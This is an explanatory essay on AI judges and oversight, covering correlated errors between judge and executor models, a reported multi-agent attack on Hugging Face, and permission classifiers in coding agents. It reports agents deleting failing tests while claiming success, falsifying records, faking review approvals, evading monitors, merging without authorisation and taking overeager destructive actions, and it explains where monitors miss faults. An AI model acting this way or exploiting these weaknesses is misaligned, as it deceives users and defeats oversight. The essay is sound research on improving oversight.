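Unlike Kim's judges, the nine judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) read the answers they marked, as a real reviewer would. They had to decide, without seeing the solutions, whether free-text answers from a range of models to 8,707 hard questions were right. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions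 (51% correct against 41%). The judge was also far too lenient with both models.

The researchers wanted to know whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They needed a measure of similarity that did not rise merely because two models were accurate, and that counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They called theirs CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It starts with the observed agreement, which is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each chooses according to its own probabilities. For option *o*, these are *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*):

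*c*_obs = average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) × *p*₂(*o*)

The next step is to calculate the agreement expected from two independent models. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has *k* options, this is:

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1)

The first term covers cases in which both are right, and the second those in which both choose the same wrong option. CAPA is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models reach:

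*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would share a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 85% instead, they exceed chance agreement by 19.7 points out of a possible 34.7, and *κ* is about 0.57. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

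Judges gave higher scores to models with a higher *κ*. The average correlation was 0.84, but some of that reflects accuracy, since capable judges are more similar to capable models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. A judge from another supplier may therefore still favor the executor if the two make the same mistakes.

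The researchers then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This is worrying because people rely more on AI judges as the work becomes too hard for humans to check.

Goel and colleagues note that they found correlations but did not establish a cause. To establish one, they would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. Their main measure also requires a fixed set of answers, while a code reviewer can miss a fault in many ways.

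### Similar errors in newer judges

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but recent studies have found the same problem in stronger judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini judges on RewardBench, a collection of paired replies in which one is known to be better. Errors by judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini judges, so using a different provider added almost no independence.

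Together, six of these judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. The standard formula for *n* judges whose errors all have the same correlation *ρ* gives nearly the same result:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* = 6 and *ρ* = 0.42, the six judges are equivalent to 1.94 independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*, so no number of such judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.4 independent ones.

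Adding five less accurate open-weight judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 because their errors fell on different items. On a second collection, about safety, it rose from 2.0 to 3.1. The pattern was less consistent there because the Gemini judges' errors were hardly more correlated than the open-weight judges' errors. The experiment did not show why strong models tend to err on the same items.

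Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at grading work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model, Jev, made confidently, even with more effort. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the criteria or disagreement among the human raters. In the last two cases, some of the "errors" may be defensible.

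*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found an even higher correlation. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event also makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, which doesn't happen when a judge checks code against a known requirement.

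### What a second check adds

Two miss rates and the correlation between the misses are enough to work out how many faults get past both checks. Take a random faulty item, and let *A* be 1 if the first check misses it and 0 if not. Let *B* be the same for the second check. Their averages are the two miss rates, *p* and *q*. The product *AB* is 1 only when both checks miss the item, so its average is the joint miss rate. The correlation *φ* between *A* and *B* is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

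*φ* = (*P*(both miss) − *pq*) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

*P*(both miss) = *pq* + *φ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If each check misses 20% of faulty items, *pq* is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. The table uses these values for 100 faulty changes, 20 of which the first judge missed.

| Correlation *φ* | Both miss | Stopped by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
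| 0 | 4% | 16 of 20 |
| 0.42 | 10.7% | about 9 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 of 20 |

The 0.42 comes from RewardBench and is only an illustration. It covers all errors in comparing pairs of replies, whereas *φ* in this formula concerns misses on faulty items. A company would have to measure *φ* on the kind of faulty work its own executor produces.

A weaker second judge can be the better choice. Suppose the first judge misses 20% of faults. If the second also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses (*φ*) is 0.5, the two together miss 12%. If the second misses 40% but its misses are independent of the first's, they miss only 8%. When every item has to pass both checks, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the lower of the two individual rates, so at worst the second check catches no additional faults. But a weaker judge may also block more good work, so its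 false alarm rate matters too.

The same reasoning applies to an executor and a single judge. An executor that hands over a faulty change has usually failed to notice the fault, so it has in effect acted as the first check. In the row for *φ* = 0.5, the second judge misses 20% of all faults but 60% of those the first judge missed (12 of 20). Similarly, a judge that does well on a general collection of faulty code may do much worse on the faults its executor overlooks.

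### The METR and Redwood investigation

Investigators recently had to use one of the models under review as a reviewer. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test began to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and, with unusual frankness, the weaknesses of their method.

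The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed their own subagents. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, of which the team used about $400,000, but did not pay for the investigation.

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The rest used an internal OpenAI research model, which the investigators could not query. There was already reason for caution about Sol, because METR's June evaluation (2026) had detected more cheating in it than in any other public model METR had run with the same software. Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to score higher.

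METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent look at the case, but it made the result worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

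The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their records. A search aimed specifically at such tampering found at least 96 affected transcripts but still missed several cases.

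The investigators could check some of the factual work. To test whether their transcripts were nearly complete, they had an analysis agent look for the action that produced each of 100 random messages. It found the exact action for 93, and the likely or certain author of six more. OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of this test on a larger sample. The investigators also compared 20 of their estimated times with exact ones from OpenAI, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

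Intentions were much harder to check. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators read selected passages of the transcripts, most of which those agents had chosen. For many anecdotes, the investigators could not read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened. They feared that the summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have detected one.

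METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI. Better prompts helped somewhat. The case does not establish that a shared model caused the leniency, because most of the agents under review were not Sol and the team did not report giving the same transcripts to another company's model for comparison. Sol may have adopted the agents' perspective simply because it was reading long stretches of their reasoning, in which case an unrelated model could have done the same.

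## What evidence reaches the judge

Even a judge with no bias towards the executor can't find a fault if what it reads contains no evidence of that fault. Suppose the executor in the online shop finds that one test of the new lockout fails, deletes that test, and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, since every remaining test passes, and a judge that reads only the report has no reason to object.

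### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The executor's closing summary | Gaps that the executor admits, or an openly stated misreading of the request | Anything the executor leaves out or misreports |
| The final output | Mistakes visible in the code or text | Skipped tests, and effects outside the files supplied |
| The full trace | Failed commands, skipped tests and unauthorised actions | Effects that the log did not record |
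| Checks the judge runs itself | Code that fails, or a system whose state differs from the report | Faults that nobody thought to test for, and improper steps on the way to a good result |

Small differences in what the judge receives can affect whether it detects a problem. In the shop, the finished test file looks normal after the deletion, but the diff shows the deleted lines. The trace also contains the failed run and perhaps the executor's reasons for removing the test, but the judge has to notice these entries in a log that may be hundreds of pages long.

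Even a complete trace records only messages and commands. You et al. point out that this text may not capture the state of files, databases, screens and live web pages. For example, if the shop's executor ran a command to add a column to the customer database, the log may record that the command finished even though the column is missing from the live database. A judge with access to the database can check for the column, but that check won't reveal that the executor copied customer records to an unsafe place along the way, which only the trace might show.

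In an earlier version of their survey, You and colleagues separated tools that collect evidence, such as one that opens a file or takes a screenshot, from tools that verify correctness, such as a theorem prover. A judge that opens the shop's test file has evidence that a test exists, but it must run the test to learn whether the lockout works.

### How often agents' reports mislead

Serious misreporting occurs in ordinary use but is uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes software for studying agents' transcripts. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

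Zhang measured two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant (for instance, the agent noted in its reasoning that its claim was false) or had serious consequences (such as unreviewed code going into production).

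| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

One agent was updating integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert. It mentioned the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary to the user it marked the integration tests as converted. Other agents merged changes into the main branch without authorisation, or falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A false claim of approval can be particularly harmful in a pipeline, because the next agent or the human approver may skip a check they believe has already been done.

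False information can also end up in the material that later agents work from. In one planning session, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and the trace shows that it returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved these choices as the user's decisions. A judge that started from this file would have checked the work against requirements the user never gave.

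A model judge, Claude Opus 5, did the scoring. The LessWrong version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* explains how the researchers checked it. Claude Fable drafted the scoring rubric from a description and annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote it where necessary. They tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe cases and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

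This procedure was mainly meant to remove false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol saw only flagged cases and could not recover any that Opus 5 had missed, so the true rates may be higher. Claude models produced about 95% of the SWE-chat responses whose model is known, so one Claude model was mostly judging the work of other Claude models.

Nobody has established why the rates in Transluce's own sessions were so much lower. The developers, tasks and models may all have differed. Zhang warns against comparing models even within the data, because each ran on a different, non-random set of sessions. A company therefore can't assume that the 2% applies to its own agents.

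Less serious misreporting is more common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. GPT-5.4 extracted the episodes and then filtered out those without enough evidence. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. Of 16,118 episodes, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work. Overall, failures became less frequent over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

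This method counts only the false reports that a developer noticed and disputed in the conversation. It misses the false reports that the developer believed, which are the ones where an independent judge would be most useful.

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. Under the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a summary oversells the work if it claims success but omits errors or timeouts that appeared in the tools' output. Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false claims, because the summary doesn't mention the problem. To find it, the judge has to read the trace or repeat the step that failed.

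### What a judge gains from reading the files

Zhuge and colleagues measured the value of better evidence in a 2024 experiment. They wrote DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks divided into 365 requirements, such as saving a model's accuracy to a named file. Three coding systems, all using GPT-4o, attempted every task with a 30-minute limit. Three human experts spent about 58 hours judging which requirements each system had met, then another 28.5 hours debating their disagreements to reach a consensus.

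The agentic judge mapped the project, located the files relevant to a requirement, read them and gave a verdict. The ordinary model judge had no tools for finding and selecting evidence. Zhuge and colleagues tested both judges with and without the executor's trace, and calculated how often each agreed with the human consensus.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, no trace | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
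| Ordinary judge with trace | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agentic judge, no trace | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agentic judge with trace | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| One human expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

These percentages can make a judge that rejects most requirements look more accurate than it is. MetaGPT met 22% of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the consensus 78% of the time. OpenHands met 43%, so the same judge would have scored 57%, only slightly below the ordinary judge without the trace. That ordinary judge passed 11% of OpenHands' requirements. Poor evidence can therefore lead a judge to reject good work as well as approve bad work.

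The researchers also added the agentic judge's abilities one at a time when it assessed OpenHands. Agreement was 65% when the judge could only answer whether a requirement was met. It rose to 76% with the map of the project, 82% when the judge could read files, and 90% when it could find the right ones. Adding passages from the trace did not raise agreement for OpenHands, although it helped with the other two systems.

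Giving the judge more material sometimes made its verdicts worse. A search tool that retrieved loosely related code lowered agreement from 90% to 86%. A memory of its previous verdicts didn't help, perhaps because one wrong verdict influenced the next. With GPT-Pilot, a trace with its end cut off was slightly worse than no trace, since the end contains most of the information about the finished state. Software that shortens long logs before a judge reads them could cause the same problem.

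The agentic judge took about two hours, compared with 86.5 hours of human work, and cost $31. The ordinary judge took 11 minutes and cost $30.

This judge only read code, although later agentic judges often run it. One of the human experts also reported running no code, and another saw no need to run it when deciding whether a system had completed its task. The judge and the experts whose consensus was used to assess it could therefore have missed the same faults, those that appear only when the program runs. The traces were unusually good. The researchers collected them with custom software and described such data as nearly inaccessible in practical situations.

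### Judges that test the result themselves

A more recent experiment gave judges access to the system the executor had left behind. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the executor's actions to restore the final state. The judge could then query the database or open the spreadsheet to check whether the attempt had succeeded.

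Each model judged the same attempts, both with access to tools and without it. Its F1 score combines the share of successful attempts that it passed with the share of its passes that were correct. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek, and smallest for the Postgres database, at 2 and 6 points. This is probably because it is hard to tell what a slide looks like from a log of clicks, while a log of database commands already contains much of what the judge needs.

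Tools did not always make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Allowing DeepSeek more steps to inspect the system improved its scores on the tasks tested, especially when the limit had been low. More reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at its medium reasoning setting but 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did no better with extended reasoning than without it.

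If half the attempts are successful, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 score of 67, so a score in the seventies is less impressive than it sounds. Shi and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for the file and database tasks, where GPT-5 mini with tools scored between 67 and 68. A company also can't tell from the score how many failed attempts the judge passed. For some of the research tasks, the "correct" labels came from a majority vote of six models, which may share mistakes.

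Tools help less when the judge already has most of what it needs. In the latest version of their survey, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three judges that were trained to reason but had no tools, on three standard tests. Most test items are pairs of finished replies, so there is often little to investigate. On JudgeBench, where one reply in each pair is objectively correct, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best judge without tools scored 67.7%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, one agentic judge led by about ten points, but the other four did worse than all three judges without tools. The systems used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

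A judge that gathers evidence can also make mistakes that an ordinary judge can't. According to You et al., it may check the wrong claim, rely on a weak source or misread a tool's result, and a long record of checks may then make its verdict look well supported. Files and web pages may contain prompt injections aimed at the judge, and its own actions may change the system it is inspecting. Some designs hide the executor's prose from the judge, but the judge still has to open files that the executor wrote.

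### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding out where a task went wrong after several agents worked on it and failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failure as its decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Let *τ* be the full sequence of steps, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistake that agent *i* made at step *t* with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones to follow from it. If the new sequence is *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾, the mistake is decisive when:

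*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the definition selects the earliest. Suppose the shop's orchestrator tells a subagent at step 2 to lock accounts after five wrong passwords per hour, although the developer didn't mention an hour. The subagent writes the code at step 5, and the judge passes it at step 9. A correct instruction at step 2 would have saved the task, and a rejection at step 9 might have too, but the definition selects step 2. This helps in repairing the orchestrator, but a judge that lets a fault through will seldom count as the cause, even if its only job was to catch such faults.

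The researchers built a dataset called Who&When to test whether models could find these errors. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, most of them assembled by an algorithm. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the annotations before they discussed the difficult cases.

GPT-4o then tried to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The table shows the average accuracy across automatically assembled and hand-built systems, both when GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the original task and when it was not.

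| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing. Reading everything at once helped the model compare the agents, but made it harder to pick out one step. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

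Approximate answers were more useful. When the model read the whole log from the hand-built system, it came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures overall. A developer could use totals for each agent to decide which one to improve first, even if many individual attributions were wrong.

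Combining two methods raised step accuracy on the hand-built system to 12.3%. The model first chose an agent from the whole log, then examined only that agent's steps. This used almost nine times as much text as a single reading. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found the right step more often than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek R1 mostly did worse.

These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures are a starting point but a poor guide to what current models can do. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol could usually trace a message to the action that produced it, but this was a simpler task because they only had to find a recorded action. To identify a decisive error, an investigator also has to work out something that isn't in any log, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

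## Separating the executor from the judge

Besides giving the judge its own context and evidence, the developer has to decide what the judge should compare the work with and what happens after an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic described two working systems in March 2026. One builds whole applications and sends faulty work back to the executor, while the other allows or blocks a coding agent's riskier actions.

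### Agreeing on the criteria first

Anthropic built the first system because its agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good. The system's three agents all ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the first version. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator (the executor) writes the code, and an evaluator (the judge) tests it.

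The planner leaves detailed technical decisions out of the specification, because a mistake in one would carry over into everything built on it. This makes the specification too general to test against, so before each stage of the work, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. The generator writes no code before then. In one project, the agreement for the third stage alone contained 27 criteria.

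Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the executor from redefining success to fit what it has built. In the online shop, the two agents might agree that an account must stay locked after the visitor clears the browser's data. Checking this would reveal whether the counter is stored in the browser. But both agents may overlook a requirement, and they will probably repeat any mistake in the planner's specification.

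After each stage, the evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets software click, type and take screenshots in a browser. It also tests the application's APIs and the state of its database. It then scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each score has its own minimum, and if any score falls short, the stage fails and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults. For example, if every minimum were 6, scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3 would fail the stage despite averaging 7.5.

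An earlier version of this loop produced single web pages, with 5 to 15 rounds of criticism per page. The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, though the engineer who built the system often preferred a page from the middle of the process to the last one. The first drafts, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, were already better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the executor what good work looks like.

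### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

Separation alone did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, probably because a developer can make the evaluator harsher without making the generator hesitant. To tune the evaluator, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to prevent them. It took several rounds before the evaluator's marks seemed reasonable.

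The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tried. Anthropic's account gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate, and one engineer judged whether the evaluator's verdicts were reasonable.

To compare the system with a single agent, the engineer asked each to build a program for making retro video games. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, although a wall the player could not jump over blocked part of the level. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the evaluator contributed.

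### When a stronger model makes the check unnecessary

Anthropic then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. Opus 4.6 could often complete tasks on its own that Opus 4.5 had managed only with the evaluator's help, so on those tasks the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense.

The evaluator remained useful on harder work. The engineer asked for a music production program. Building it took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users could not move clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing. It was less helpful with the music itself, because Claude cannot hear.

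A simple calculation shows when a judge is worth its cost. If the executor's work is faulty with probability *p*, the judge catches a share *c* of the faults, and each uncaught fault costs *L*, the judge saves on average:

*p* × *c* × *L*

A stronger executor lowers *p*. It may also lower *c* if the judge runs the same model, because the remaining faults may be ones that model can't recognise. But *L* can be so large that a check is worthwhile even when faults are rare, as with an agent that could delete a company's live database.

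### A permission check that ignores the agent's explanations

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) discusses such actions. In auto mode, a separate classifier model decides, in place of the user, whether the coding agent may carry out an action. Anthropic was mainly concerned about overeager agents, which try to help but go beyond what the user wanted. When one user asked an agent to cancel a job, the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

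Fixed rules let low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead, and the classifier judges the rest in two stages. In the first, it outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the output is "block", the same model processes the same material again, this time reasoning before it makes the final decision. This limits the reasoning, which is slower and takes more compute, to the few doubtful cases.

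The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent is trying to run. The software removes everything else the agent has written, since that text may argue persuasively for the action, for example by claiming that the user has implicitly approved it. It also removes the results of tool calls, where prompt injections are most likely to appear.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. The company thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

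The restriction is consistent with the experiments in which judges did better with more evidence, because those judges had to decide whether finished work met its requirements. A permission check has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and the best evidence for that is in the user's own words. But if the agent tries to delete a particular job that the user never named, the restriction prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent found the name in a tool's output or invented it.

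The software can supply some of the missing facts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now checks for unsaved code changes before running a command that would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier then doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

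| | False alarms, normal use | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. But it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may catch more or less often.

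In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread what the user had consented to. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. The classifier treated the general request as consent to the force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no change that was worth its side effects. The evaluator in the application-building system similarly identified a problem and then accepted a poor reason to let it pass.

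Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure auto mode*, sets a strict standard for consent. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers only one action. Users can also impose conditions, such as telling the agent not to push code until they have reviewed it, and the agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding for itself that the condition has been met. However, the classifier gets these conditions only from the conversation, so they can be lost when the software shortens a long session. A fixed rule in the settings does not have this problem.

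Some restrictions resemble the separation of duties in accounting. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks an agent from approving its own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, or deleting a test that guards access control. The last restriction would probably cover deleting the lockout test in the online shop.

The 17% applies to the March version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier caught more dangerous commands in tests than human approvers did. It also reports a test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, in which changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% can't replace the 17% as an estimate for overeager agents. Anthropic still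 advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI introduced a similar check in April for its coding agent, Codex, which can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for separating the executor from the reviewer because the executor's training pushes it to complete the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it changes who approves requests but leaves the executor's permissions the same.

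The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic and blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed about 10% of those actions, compared with 17% for Claude Code, but Anthropic used real cases and OpenAI used synthetic ones, so the figures don't show which check is better. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers sometimes misled the reviewer and that it should not be treated as a security guarantee.

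### Inherited authority

Relying on the user's messages creates a problem when one agent delegates work to another. A subagent starts in a new conversation, where the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anything the orchestrator asks for then appears to come from the user, so the subagent's task inherits the user's authority even if the user knows nothing about it.

Suppose the online shop's orchestrator decides that an old table of login records is in the way and tells a subagent to delete it from the live database. From the orchestrator's conversation, a classifier can tell that the developer never asked for the deletion, but the subagent's conversation opens with an instruction to delete that table. A precise instruction from the orchestrator is especially misleading because it resembles the explicit consent that the classifier checks for.

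Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handoff as well. Before a subagent starts, the classifier examines the task while the user's messages are still available for comparison, and can refuse the delegation. Each action the subagent takes then goes through the usual permission check. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the subagent's work again, because a prompt injection in a file or web page may have redirected a subagent whose original task was harmless. In current versions, the classifier also reviews messages between agents before the software delivers them.

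If the classifier finds a problem in the review at the end, the orchestrator still receives the subagent's report, with a security notice at the top. The orchestrator, which is also an agent, must then decide how seriously to take the notice, and by then any harmful action has already happened. The check at the start can prevent harm, but it sees only a description of the task. Anthropic does not give separate error rates for the two checks, so it is unclear how well each one works.

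### Critics with a veto

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran et al., 2026) describes a financial analysis system with more than 50 specialised agents, in which any of several judges can stop the work. A planner writes a plan with acceptance criteria, and the user must approve it before anything runs. Other agents then write and run the code. One critic examines the code, another examines the charts, and a third compares the final output with the user's request.

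If any critic rejects the work, it goes back to the agents that produced it, which try again under the same plan. After repeated rejections, the system asks the user for help. The agents that write the code can't declare it finished, even if it passes its tests.

A veto catches more faults than a majority vote but blocks more good work. Suppose three critics examine the same item and err independently. Each misses 20% of faulty items and blocks 5% of good ones.

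| Rule | Faulty items passed | Good items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one critic can block | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must agree to block | 10.4% | 0.7% |

A veto therefore suits work where a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary revision. Its advantage shrinks when the critics tend to miss the same faults.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report the outcomes of 522 sessions with their company's product:

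| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 130 |
| Passed after the code critic objected | 337 |
| Passed after the chart critic objected | 7 |
| Passed after the output critic objected | 7 |
| User rejected the result | 41 |

The researchers count the 481 sessions (92.1%) that users did not reject as successes. This is generous, because a user may accept an analysis without noticing that it is wrong. They also assume there was an error in all 392 sessions where a critic objected or the user rejected the result, although they had no way to measure false alarms. Some of the objections may have sent good work back for revision.

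Catching many of the errors would not require a model. In one example, the code critic rejected data from invoices because numbers, dates or amounts were missing. A fixed rule that rejects empty fields would catch these too, with less computation and the same result every time. The output critic's task was harder, and it caught only 7 of the 48 problem sessions that reached it. The researchers attribute the other 41 to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases that depended on information the critics did not have.

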